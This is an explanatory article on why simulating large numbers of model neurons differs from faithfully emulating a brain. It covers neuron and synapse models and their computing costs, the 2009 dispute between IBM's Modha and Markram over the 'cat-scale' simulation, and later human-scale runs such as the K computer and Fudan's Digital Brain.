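# Why Simulating Many Neurons Is Not the Same as Simulating a Brain

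## Simulated neurons, scale and fidelity

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates the activity of model neurons, usually many of them joined in a network. Neuroscientists use these programs to study how the behaviour of cells adds up to perception, movement or memory, and to try experiments that would be impossible on a living animal. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse of a nerve cell. Calculating a single impulse took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator, according to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a study of what it would take to copy a brain into software. Since 2005 computers have run networks with as many neuron-like units as a cat's cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain) or a whole human brain. The number of units is easy to report and compare, but it doesn't determine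 what each unit does, how the units connect, or whether the network behaves like anything alive.

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires, sending a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond, along a thin fibre called the axon to other neurons. Neurons affect one another through connections called synapses, most of which work by releasing a chemical that lets current flow into or out of the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. The strength of a synapse is called its weight. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, most with thousands of synapses, and neuroscientists think much of what a person has learned is stored in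 the weights.

### The point neuron

Most very large simulations use a point neuron, a model cell with no shape. It sums its inputs at a single point and fires when the sum passes a threshold. The commonest version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which goes back to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque in 1907:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I$$

Here V is the cell's voltage, V_rest the voltage it settles at when left alone, I the incoming current and R the resistance of the membrane. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest at a speed set by the time constant τ. The model also has a separate rule that when V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. The equation does not describe the spike itself, which is only an entry in a list of times.

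Suppose τ is 20 ms, a steady input gives a drive R I of 20 mV, the threshold is 15 mV above rest, and the cell resets to rest after firing. Without a threshold, the voltage would climb towards 20 mV above rest along the curve 20(1 − e^(−t/20)). It reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) = 5/20, at t = 20 ln(20/5) = 27.7 ms. The program then resets the voltage and the climb restarts, so the cell fires about 36 times a second. A drive of 30 mV shortens the interval to 13.9 ms and doubles the rate. With a drive of 15 mV or less, the cell never fires, because the leak cancels the input before the voltage passes the threshold.

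In a network, the current varies. Each arriving spike slightly raises or lowers the neuron's voltage, in proportion to the weight of the synapse it came through, and the computer updates every neuron at every time step.

Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes very little arithmetic. Izhikevich's *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004) counts four operations and one comparison for each simulated millisecond. But the model reproduces only about three of the twenty firing behaviours of real neurons that the paper lists. It cannot fire in bursts, spike on release from inhibition, or shift its threshold according to its recent activity. Izhikevich advised avoiding the model "by all means" unless the aim is mathematical analysis.

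Izhikevich had a rival model to offer, which adds a second equation for a recovery variable u:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a(bv - u)$$

It reproduces all twenty behaviours with a reset rule and four adjustable numbers, using 13 operations per millisecond. That figure assumes a coarse time step. The survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that accurate spike times can require hundreds or thousands of operations. The 2004 numbers were nevertheless widely accepted, and Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) re-examined them.

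Even so, the simple model is still used. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues take it as the starting point for more general models in *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook. The textbook chapter *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons* presents the model's simplicity as an advantage but warns that it can lead to wrong conclusions. Both positions are reasonable, because whether the missing behaviours matter depends on what a network is for. Researchers have tested this with models of mouse cortex at two levels of detail.

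### Simpler and more detailed neurons

A firing-rate unit is simpler still, since it has no spikes. It adds up its weighted inputs and puts out one number, the average rate at which a neuron, or a whole population of neurons, is firing. It and most artificial neural networks descend from the unit that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, which put out 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each update takes a few operations, and updates can be further apart than in a spiking model. But a firing-rate unit leaves out the timing of individual spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some visual recognition happens faster than a neuron could signal an average rate, and that some synapses change according to the order in which two cells fire, to within about 5 ms.

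Above the point neuron comes the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which replaces the fixed threshold with a physical account of the spike. The membrane contains ion channels, pores that let particular charged atoms through, and many of them open and close with the voltage:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V-E_K) - g_L(V-E_L)$$

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current reverses. The variables m, h and n run between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened, and each has its own differential equation that depends on V. The equations produce a spike without a separate rule for it. Sodium rushes in and drives the voltage up, then the sodium gates shut and potassium flows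 out. Experimenters can measure many of the parameters, so a modeller can represent a drug that blocks sodium channels by lowering g_Na. The point neuron has no corresponding parameter. Izhikevich estimated that the model takes 120 operations for every 0.1 ms step, or 1,200 per millisecond, about 240 times as many as the integrate-and-fire cell.

Real neurons also branch, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into connected pieces that follow its branches, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Each piece has a Hodgkin-Huxley-type equation with an added term for the current from neighbouring pieces, which is proportional to the difference in voltage. The model can therefore include events that stay within one branch, such as a local spike triggered by several inputs landing close together, and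 these events let a single cell perform some of the computations of a small network. A model that follows every branch of a cell may need around 10,000 pieces, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as a single compartment. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that, in many situations, a simpler model with two to five compartments captures the main interactions between the branches and the cell body.

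More detailed models track the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell, and the most detailed, molecular dynamics, simulate the motion of individual atoms. Molecular dynamics runs typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of biological time, the time that passes for the simulated cell, and reach a few microseconds on the best machines, but an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Nobody can simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to see it fire, so the method mainly supplies numbers for coarser models.

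Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a computer would need to run a human brain in real time, one second of biological time per second of computing, at each level of detail:

| What the program represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of neuron populations | 10^15 |
| Spiking point neurons and their synapses | 10^18 |
| Compartments with ion channels | 10^22 |
| The same, plus chemical concentrations | 10^25 |
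| The same, plus proteins | 10^26 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

These are order-of-magnitude guesses that Sandberg and Bostrom call debatable, but they explain why human-scale simulations use point neurons. The supercomputer El Capitan, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, which is in theory enough for the second row but several thousand times too few for the third. Most of the operations in the second row simulate synapses. A hundred billion integrate-and-fire neurons, at five operations each per millisecond, would need only 5 × 10^14 operations a second by themselves.

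Simulating neurons in detail takes a lot of computing in practice, even at far smaller sizes. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites a biophysically detailed model of one region of rat cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity.

### Static synapses and plasticity

Synapse models also vary in detail. The simplest is a static synapse, whose strength never changes during the run, so every spike gives the receiving cell a push of the same size. More detailed models let the push rise and fade over some milliseconds. Others add short-term effects, in which a recently active synapse becomes weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds.

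Learning needs plasticity, a lasting change in the strength or existence of synapses as a result of activity. A common rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell, the weight goes up; if it fires shortly after, the weight goes down. With Δt for the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, the usual form is

$$\Delta w = A_+e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+}\ \ (\Delta t>0), \qquad \Delta w = -A_-e^{\Delta t/\tau_-}\ \ (\Delta t<0)$$

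where A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change and the two time constants, typically tens of milliseconds, set how close together the spikes must come. The rule is a simplification. In living tissue the result also depends on how often the cells fire and whether they fire in bursts, and about 200 kinds of molecule take part.

Modellers often leave plasticity out because synapses far outnumber neurons, so storing and updating each extra variable per synapse takes a lot of memory and computation. But a network of static synapses cannot learn. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a whole brain with static synapses to a mind "trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new memories.

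### What most large models leave out

Dendritic branches and plasticity are the two features left out most directly because of the computing power they require. Many models also reduce cell types to two, excitatory and inhibitory, while a real cortex has many classes of neuron that differ in shape, firing pattern and which neurons they connect to.

Simulations usually leave out chemical modulation. Dopamine, hormones and hundreds of small proteins called neuropeptides change how whole groups of neurons respond over seconds to hours, so the same wiring can produce different activity at different times. Zanichelli and colleagues note that worms lacking a single neuropeptide can show clear defects in behaviour. Large models also tend to omit glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which influence signalling, though neuroscientists have not settled how much.

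An animal's movements change what it senses, which changes its next movement. A simulated network without eyes or muscles has no such loop, and its input is whatever the modeller supplies, often random noise.

Careful studies, like simulations run for publicity, can leave out parts of the brain's biology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of a "moderately complex" human brain model with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. They left out modulation, glia and long-term plasticity, and acknowledged that such a model could not form new memories. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any serious copy of a brain must include a wiring diagram, modulatory systems and some non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and plasticity, and finds that no existing model has them all.

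### Scale and fidelity

Scale is the number of neurons and synapses in a simulation. Fidelity is how closely the simulation's parts, wiring, activity and behaviour match those of the animal it represents. With a bigger computer, a modeller can increase scale by adding more copies of the same unit, but fidelity increases only when the model matches measurements from an animal.

In practice, a larger simulation can easily have less detailed neurons. One simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe had only 16 Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum, but gave them 4,500 compartments each and fed them input from 244,000 smaller cells. Simulating two seconds of activity took two and a half hours on 128 processors. In 2006 another group simulated 22 million neurons with six compartments each and 11 billion synapses, and each second of biological time took 5,942 seconds to compute. The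 second model was far larger and its cells were far cruder, but we can't tell from those differences which model better represented its part of the brain.

More detail does not necessarily make a simulated neuron more faithful, though. A detailed neuron has many more parameters, and modellers must guess the ones nobody has measured or tune them until the output looks right. But quite different sets of parameters can produce the same activity, a property called degeneracy, so a good match does not prove that the parameters are correct. Schons considers the shortage of data a greater obstacle than computing power, even for the worm and the fly.

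How a model needs to match the brain depends on its purpose. Bossard and colleagues observe that a model may miss every individual spike and still get the variability or average activity of a population right, while a detailed model may do the reverse. They conclude that a model's adequacy depends on the quantity it is meant to explain. Anyone claiming fidelity therefore has to specify what the model matches and at what level. Calling a model "whole brain" does not provide that information. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term for models with at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons, which is a rule about scale.

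### Simulation and emulation

Scientists ordinarily use "simulation" for any program that computes the activity of model neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom use it more strictly, for reproducing a system's outward results, and use "emulation" for also reproducing the internal causes of those results. They took "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by reproducing the workings of the other's processor and memory.

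They define the distinction formally. Suppose a brain has a state x, and a rule f determines its next state from its current state and input. The brain's output depends on x. A program simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its rule is f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

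Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the idea with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary alone is not enough to reproduce the writer's memories because it contains far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

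A network of billions of point neurons whose output nobody has compared with an animal's is a simulation in the everyday sense, but it does not meet even the narrower strict test of matching outward results. A model with the right kind of causal mechanisms may still reproduce the brain poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling something a brain emulation and propose measuring its faithfulness separately, on graded scales.

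Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original brain might have done under the same noise. It does not have to repeat the brain spike for spike, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until two runs no longer resemble each other, and living brains are noisy.

Every emulation also has a stated level of detail, below which the modeller assumes that everything can be ignored, just as a computer emulator can ignore the currents in the original machine's transistors. No one has shown that brains have such a level, or where it lies. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted placed it somewhere between spiking networks and models that track the chemistry inside each cell. By the estimates above, the computing power these two kinds of model need differs by a factor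 of ten million. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

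## IBM's cat-scale simulation and Markram's letter

On 18 November 2009, at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, IBM announced that its researchers had simulated a network with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. A day later the team won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing. Within a week Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who ran a rival brain simulation in Switzerland, told IBM's chief technology officer in a letter that the announcement was a scam. He complained that the simulated neurons were crude, but also about borrowed computing power and misleading publicity, which better neurons would not have fixed.

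### From mouse scale to cat scale

Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California, led the work. His group had written C2, a simulator that spread a network of neurons over thousands of processors. In February 2007 he reported a run with 8 million neurons, 80 per cent of them excitatory, and 6,300 synapses per neuron (Modha, 2007). The programmers made up the wiring pattern instead of copying it from an animal. Each second of biological time took ten seconds to compute. Modha called such programs "the linear accelerators of neuroscience", meaning large instruments for running experiments.

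That November, Modha (2007) summarised a rat-scale run with 55 million point neurons and 442 billion synapses. C2 updated every neuron at each time step but processed a synapse only when a spike reached it. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so this saved a great deal of computing. Piore, in *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain*, a magazine profile of Modha, credits the change with a thousandfold speedup.

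Modha (2009) listed the group's runs in *Archives for 2009*, a page of posts from his blog. The table shows them in order, with the cat-scale counts from the conference paper.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Time step | Slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of mouse cortex, December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 1 ms | 10 times |
| Rat scale, April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 1 ms | 10 times |
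| 1% of human cortex, March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Cat scale, November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.1 ms | 100 to 1,000 times |

Every row works out to between 16 and 20 bytes of memory per synapse. From the first run to the last, memory grew 144-fold and the number of synapses about 180-fold. The networks grew because IBM had access to bigger machines, and the cat-scale run filled the biggest one available.

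### What the cat-scale network contained

*The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reported two simulations run on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. One had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, with wiring based on measurements of animal brains. The other had 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses, with wiring drawn at random according to set probabilities. The publicity rounded these counts to the nearest power of ten, giving "1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses". A cat's cortex has almost a billion neurons and more than six trillion synapses, so the claim about size was sound.

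The neurons were point neurons, slightly more complex than the leaky integrate-and-fire cell because they could adapt, slowing their firing under a steady input. The synapses were plastic, each with its own weight, and reproduced the rise and fall of current through four major types of synaptic channel. Spikes took time to travel along the axons.

Piore traces the assumption behind the wiring to experiments by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur, who connected the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets grew up able to see, and Modha concluded that one basic circuit, copied many times, might serve for the whole cortex. He found a mathematical description of such a circuit in work on cats. It was a statistical map of the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex's six layers, which gave the average number of connections from one group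 to another but not which cells were connected.

C2 therefore filled its memory with copies of an average piece of cat cortex, joined to a model of the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. A real cat's cortex is divided into areas for vision, movement and so on, linked by long fibres. Modha wrote that his group was still working on separate areas and the long-range connections between them. The network matched a cat's cortex in scale and local wiring statistics but lacked its layout.

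Modha said the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, and in one place 83 times slower. The speed depended on how active the network was, because C2 did more work when more spikes arrived. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a later paper on simulating the human brain, gives the slowdown as 643 times for each hertz of average firing rate. At one spike per neuron per second, a second of biological time would have taken almost eleven minutes to simulate.

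### What the team measured

The researchers gave the network a stimulus, which in one film was the shape of the IBM logo, and recorded how activity spread. They could follow the voltage of single cells, the activity of whole populations, or summed signals like those that scalp electrodes record. Modha wrote that the activity moved through the layers in a pattern "remarkably similar" to the one seen in experiments on real brains. In other runs the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep or quiet waking. Modha also warned viewers that the film showed a signal passing through the network, which was not learning the logo.

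These results are limited evidence of realistic activity. In his post, Modha gave no figure for how closely the patterns matched and described no trial in which the team scrambled the cat-derived wiring and gave the network the same stimulus. Without such a trial, a reader can't tell whether the cat's circuit produced the wave or whether any large layered network of excitatory and inhibitory cells would have done so. The team did not test behaviour because the network had no body and no task, and Modha himself said that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat".

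### From "cat-scale" to "cat brain"

Modha described the result as exceeding the scale of cat cerebral cortex. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every interviewer who called it a cat brain, insisting on "cat-scale". Most headlines left out "scale". Popular Science's *IBM’s Blue Gene Supercomputer Models a Cat’s Entire Brain* (2009) added that IBM had simulated "a full rat brain" in 2007. The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) had a similar headline but gave the size and slowdown correctly. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* reported that the computer was tracing how a cat's thoughts are formed.

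A writer for the magazine Discover reported that the simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat" and credited it to an algorithm called BlueMatter. BlueMatter was separate work from the same announcement, and it mapped the long fibres of the human brain from magnetic resonance scans.

IBM's partners had made these mistakes easier. Berkeley Lab (2009), where one of the paper's four authors worked, announced the first "near real-time" cortical simulation of "a brain" with a billion neurons. The simulation took at least 83 seconds to compute each second of activity, which is not near real time in any ordinary sense. The laboratory also described progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates" the brain's abilities for sensation, perception and action, although the network had shown none of them. In his post, Modha also forecast that a near real-time simulation at human scale might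 be possible in 2019.

The pseudonymous blogger Al Fin was among the readers who objected at once. *Actually, No, IBM Did NOT Simulate a Cat's Brain* (2009) praised the engineering but pointed out that a cat's brain has specialised regions, glia and blood vessels that IBM's network lacked. Al Fin called the human-scale forecast preposterous, arguing that it made sense only to someone who already accepted that IBM had simulated a cat's brain.

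### Markram's letter

Markram was a leading expert on synapses and also a competitor. He directed the Blue Brain Project at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, which was building a far smaller model of rat cortex out of multi-compartment neurons. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung writes that IBM and Markram's institute signed an agreement in 2005 to show off IBM's fastest supercomputer by using it to simulate the brain. He says the relationship soured when Modha started a competing project inside IBM.

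Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, dates the letter to 23 November. Markram addressed it to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to many reporters. It contained six numbered points.

Markram first criticized the lack of biological detail. He wrote that IBM's units were point neurons, "missing 99.999% of the brain", with no branches, no detailed ion channels, the simplest possible equation and "totally trivial synapses". He also called the use of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule he had helped to discover, a joke. He was right about the branches and ion channels but exaggerated the rest. The neurons adapted, and the synapses had four types of channel and changeable weights, which is more than the simplest equations provide. The percentage can't be checked, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a brain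 a model leaves out.

His second and third points concerned computing power. Markram wrote that such simulations had existed for decades as artificial neural networks. He said his own group had run tens of millions of point neurons as a benchmark before buying its supercomputer, and could run a billion if it had a machine like IBM's. He saw no new simulation technology, and listed existing programs that he said could do the same job. In a comment under Al Fin's post, he added that Eugene Izhikevich had already simulated 100 billion point neurons on desktop computers in 2005, and that only memory limited the size of such simulations.

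IBM's own figures support Markram on memory, but his case on software is weaker. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 per cent between processor cores. Chandler's university was working for rivals of IBM in the same research programme, so he had little reason to flatter the company. Markram said other programs could match the run but named none that had done so on a machine of that size.

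Whether the software was new has little to do with whether the network resembled a brain, since both old and new programs can be used for good or bad neuroscience.

In his fourth and fifth points, Markram wrote that the network was "light years away from a cat brain", less complex even than an ant's, and that no qualified neuroscientist would disagree. It had thousands of times as many neurons as an ant's brain, so he must have meant another kind of complexity, but he did not define it. His sixth point was that the work had nothing to do with reverse engineering, which means working out how a thing is built by studying it. He also asked where Modha had got the labels mouse, rat and cat. They came almost entirely from counts of neurons and synapses.

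Markram ended his letter by attacking IBM, DARPA (the US defence research agency that had funded the work) and the committee that awarded it the Gordon Bell Prize. His complaint about the award was misplaced, because the prize is for advances in high-performance computing. His charge of "mass deception" was fairer as a criticism of the headlines and some of the institutional publicity than of Modha, who had disowned the strongest claim before Markram wrote.

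Markram complained at length about publicity and missing detail but said little about missing evidence. He never asked what measurements the IBM team had compared with a cat's, or proposed a test that the network should pass. Other scientists raised those questions about both IBM's simulation and Markram's own project.

### Modha's defence

Before the announcement, Modha told the New York Times that the simulation was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function", according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). He described it as a tool for testing hypotheses about the brain's structure, dynamics and algorithms. In his blog post he wrote that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks, and he hoped that a model with realistic components would help them find out.

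The simulation also had an engineering purpose. DARPA's SyNAPSE programme aimed to build low-power electronics modelled on the brain, and Modha's group was designing a chip for it. He described the cat-scale network as equal to 1,000 such chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. Engineers could replace C2's neurons and synapses with models of proposed hardware and compare designs before building them.

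The defence succeeds for chip design, because the engineers needed to know how a billion simple units would communicate, and ion channels would not have helped them. It is less convincing for neuroscience. An instrument is useful for testing ideas about the brain only if its users know when to trust its results, and a general similarity in how waves spread does not establish that. If a hypothesis failed in C2, a neuroscientist would still have to work out whether the hypothesis, the simple neurons or the averaged wiring was at fault.

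### What detailed neurons would have changed

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, discussed the dispute in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (Sejnowski, 2010), an article for Scientific American Mind. He said the central question was "What does it mean to model the cat brain?" and placed Modha and Markram at opposite extremes. Modha's simplified neurons might leave out something essential, while Markram's detailed neurons required a nearly endless list of facts, many of them unknown. Sejnowski suggested that they compare their models directly to find out how much brain function is lost when the neurons are simple.

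Markram's first objection would not have applied if IBM's neurons had had branches and ion channels, but someone else could then have objected that they lacked some finer detail. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody knew which part of the brain a model had to reproduce to get cognition. Markram thought it was the neuron, Olds said, but it might be the ion channels or the tiny spines on which many synapses sit. So a complaint about missing detail matters only when the critic can show that the missing part changes the result, which Markram did not do in his letter.

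More realistic neurons would not have improved the wiring. Seung agreed that Blue Brain's neurons were more faithful than Modha's, but he ranked Modha's above simple units that only add up weighted votes, which undercuts Markram's claim that IBM had run ordinary artificial neural networks. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, a complete map of its neurons and synapses, so Markram also had to connect his neurons by a rule. The rule held that synapses form at random wherever the branches of two cells touch, and experimenters had already found violations of it. Seung argued that if the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too, however good the cells.

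Seung's main criticism concerned evidence. He wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how anyone could know that Markram wasn't a scammer too. Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion for success. Adding detail to the model doesn't provide one, and because of degeneracy it can make a good match to the data less informative.

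Sejnowski found that the activity in both groups' large simulations looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. He attributed this to the absence of senses and movement. Both models also lacked the cerebellum, which organises movements, the amygdala, which helps to create emotional states, and the spinal cord. Modha had presented the alternation between active and quiet periods as a sign of realism, which it may be if the comparison is with sleeping cortex. A network that receives no information from the world and cannot act in it is unlikely to produce more than sleep-like activity, even if its neurons are modelled perfectly.

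Simulating a billion neurons in more detail, with multiple compartments each, would have needed thousands of times more computation, so Markram could not have called the run trivial. But unless the researchers also compared the simulated activity with a cat's, the run would still have shown mainly that they had a large enough computer.

Markram's complaint about publicity would also have applied to a model with detailed neurons. "Cat brain" would have been a misleading name for a billion of them wired by a statistical rule, with no eyes or legs. Specialists used the phrase too. Sejnowski wrote that Modha had announced a program that "simulated a cat brain", and Seung described the announcement in nearly the same words. Markram was not cautious about his own work either. In a 2009 lecture he had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and Modha gave about the same date for running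 the basic elements of a human brain in real time. Sejnowski expected the result to resemble, at best, "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one".

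## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Markram argued that IBM's network was nothing new, citing as one example a 2005 simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. It had 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain, and ran on 27 ordinary processors.

### The runs of 2005 and 2013

The web page *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces Izhikevich's own account. The model had almost a quadrillion (10^15) synapses and represented a 300 mm by 300 mm sheet of cortex, together with the thalamus. It produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which are also recorded from living brains, and clusters of neurons that switched between active and quiet states. Simulating one second took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

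*large brain simulations* (Gruber, 2013) reposts the institute's description of the work. The institute had a smaller model with plasticity, 24 types of multi-compartment neuron, and anatomy taken from cat visual cortex. To reach human size, Izhikevich kept the anatomy and dropped the plasticity. The institute presented the run as a benchmark of the computing resources a model of this size would need. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* expresses more interest in the smallest, simplest and slowest brain that would show intelligence.

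Izhikevich's cluster could not have stored the wiring. At four bytes per weight, a quadrillion synapses fill 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes), or about 150,000 gigabytes per processor. The program must have recalculated each neuron's connections whenever it needed them and then discarded them. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* (Azevedo Carvalho, Contassot-Vivier and colleagues, 2020) lists a later model by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman among the early uses of this technique.

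In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer, then one of the world's fastest machines, to simulate a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from RIKEN, the Japanese institute that ran the machine, put this at 1 per cent of the network in a human brain. Each simulated second took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors. The team had about 3,000 times as many processors as Izhikevich but simulated about one-sixtieth as many neurons, mainly because it stored its synapses, in a form that could change during a run. A neuron count is therefore a poor guide even to the size of the computing job unless the report also explains how the synapses were treated.

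The K computer team connected its neurons at random. RIKEN said the simulation was meant to test the software and the machine, and "was not supposed to provide new insight into the brain". Markus Diesmann, who led the work, predicted that exascale computers, which perform 10^18 operations a second, would be able to simulate a whole brain at the level of single cells and synapses.

### The memory cost of synapses

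Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from about 100 trillion to a quadrillion. The smallest useful record of a synapse is its weight, and an abstract from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) gives the typical minimum as 32 bits, or four bytes. For 100 trillion synapses, that comes to 400 terabytes. The program also has to store which neuron each synapse leads to and how long a spike takes to get there. At four bytes each, these bring the total to 1.2 petabytes. Synapses that learn need more memory. At the K computer's 24 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion of them take 2.4 petabytes.

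Storing ten four-byte numbers for each of 86 billion point neurons takes 3.4 terabytes, less than a hundredth of the memory needed for the synaptic weights alone.

Recalculating the wiring avoids most of this storage. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a programmer can give each neuron its own seed. Each time the neuron fires, the program uses the seed to regenerate the same list of targets and weights, delivers the pushes, and discards the list.

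Azevedo Carvalho and colleagues pick the targets by going through the candidate neurons in order and accepting each one with probability

$$P = \frac{r_s}{r_c}$$

where r_s is the number of connections still to place and r_c the number of candidates left. With two connections to place among five candidates, the first candidate has a probability of 2/5. If the draw accepts it, the second has 1/4, and if not, 2/4. The procedure always ends with exactly two connections.

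Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, simulated a model of macaque visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses on a single graphics processor (GPU). Their results matched those from a supercomputer, and the simulation ran up to 35 per cent faster than it had on more than 1,000 supercomputer nodes (the individual computers that make up a supercomputer).

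The technique only suits synapses whose weights do not change. If a synapse grew stronger, the formula would restore its old weight at the next spike. Azevedo Carvalho and colleagues recommend it for simulating a network over a short period, where the slow changes that produced the network do not matter.

### The Digital Brain

Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built the Digital Brain, a simulation of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 GPUs. They described it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), which appeared in Nature Computational Science in 2024. In *Digital Twin Brain*, the group called the earlier billion-neuron networks a "toy in science" because their wiring was unrelated to that of a human brain.

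The Fudan group based its model on magnetic resonance imaging, which divides the brain into voxels, in this case cubes 3 mm across. The group used the scans to set the number of neurons in each voxel, with an average of 834,000 in the cortex and 42.5 million in the cerebellum. It took the connections between voxels from diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water along bundles of axons. Only about 7 per cent of possible pairs of voxels were connected. Inside each cortical voxel, the neurons form a layered circuit. Voxels elsewhere have only two groups of neurons, one excitatory (80 per cent) and one inhibitory (20 per cent).

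That simplification affects most of the model's 86 billion units. About 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known to anatomists for its regular, repeating circuit, and the model leaves that circuit out.

At an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, the program took 65 seconds to simulate each second of biological time, and at 30 spikes it took 119. This was far faster than any earlier simulation of similar size. Neurons in the model differ greatly in how many connections they send out, so some processors get much more traffic than others. The group's main technical achievement was to spread this load across the processors.

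The group then fitted the model to a functional magnetic resonance imaging scan of a resting person. These scans track neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygen, with a delay of a few seconds. As each frame came in, the program adjusted the synapse strengths in each voxel to bring the simulated signal closer to the recorded one, a method weather forecasters call data assimilation. The settings converged within three or four frames. The simulated signal still lagged slightly, so the group shifted it by two frames, the shift that gave the best match. The correlation between the two signals then averaged 0.93 across all voxels, out of a maximum of 1.

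The group compared the model with the same recording it had used to tune the model, so the high correlation mainly shows that the tuning worked. In a visual evaluation task, with the shift kept at its value from the resting experiment, the correlation was over 0.65.

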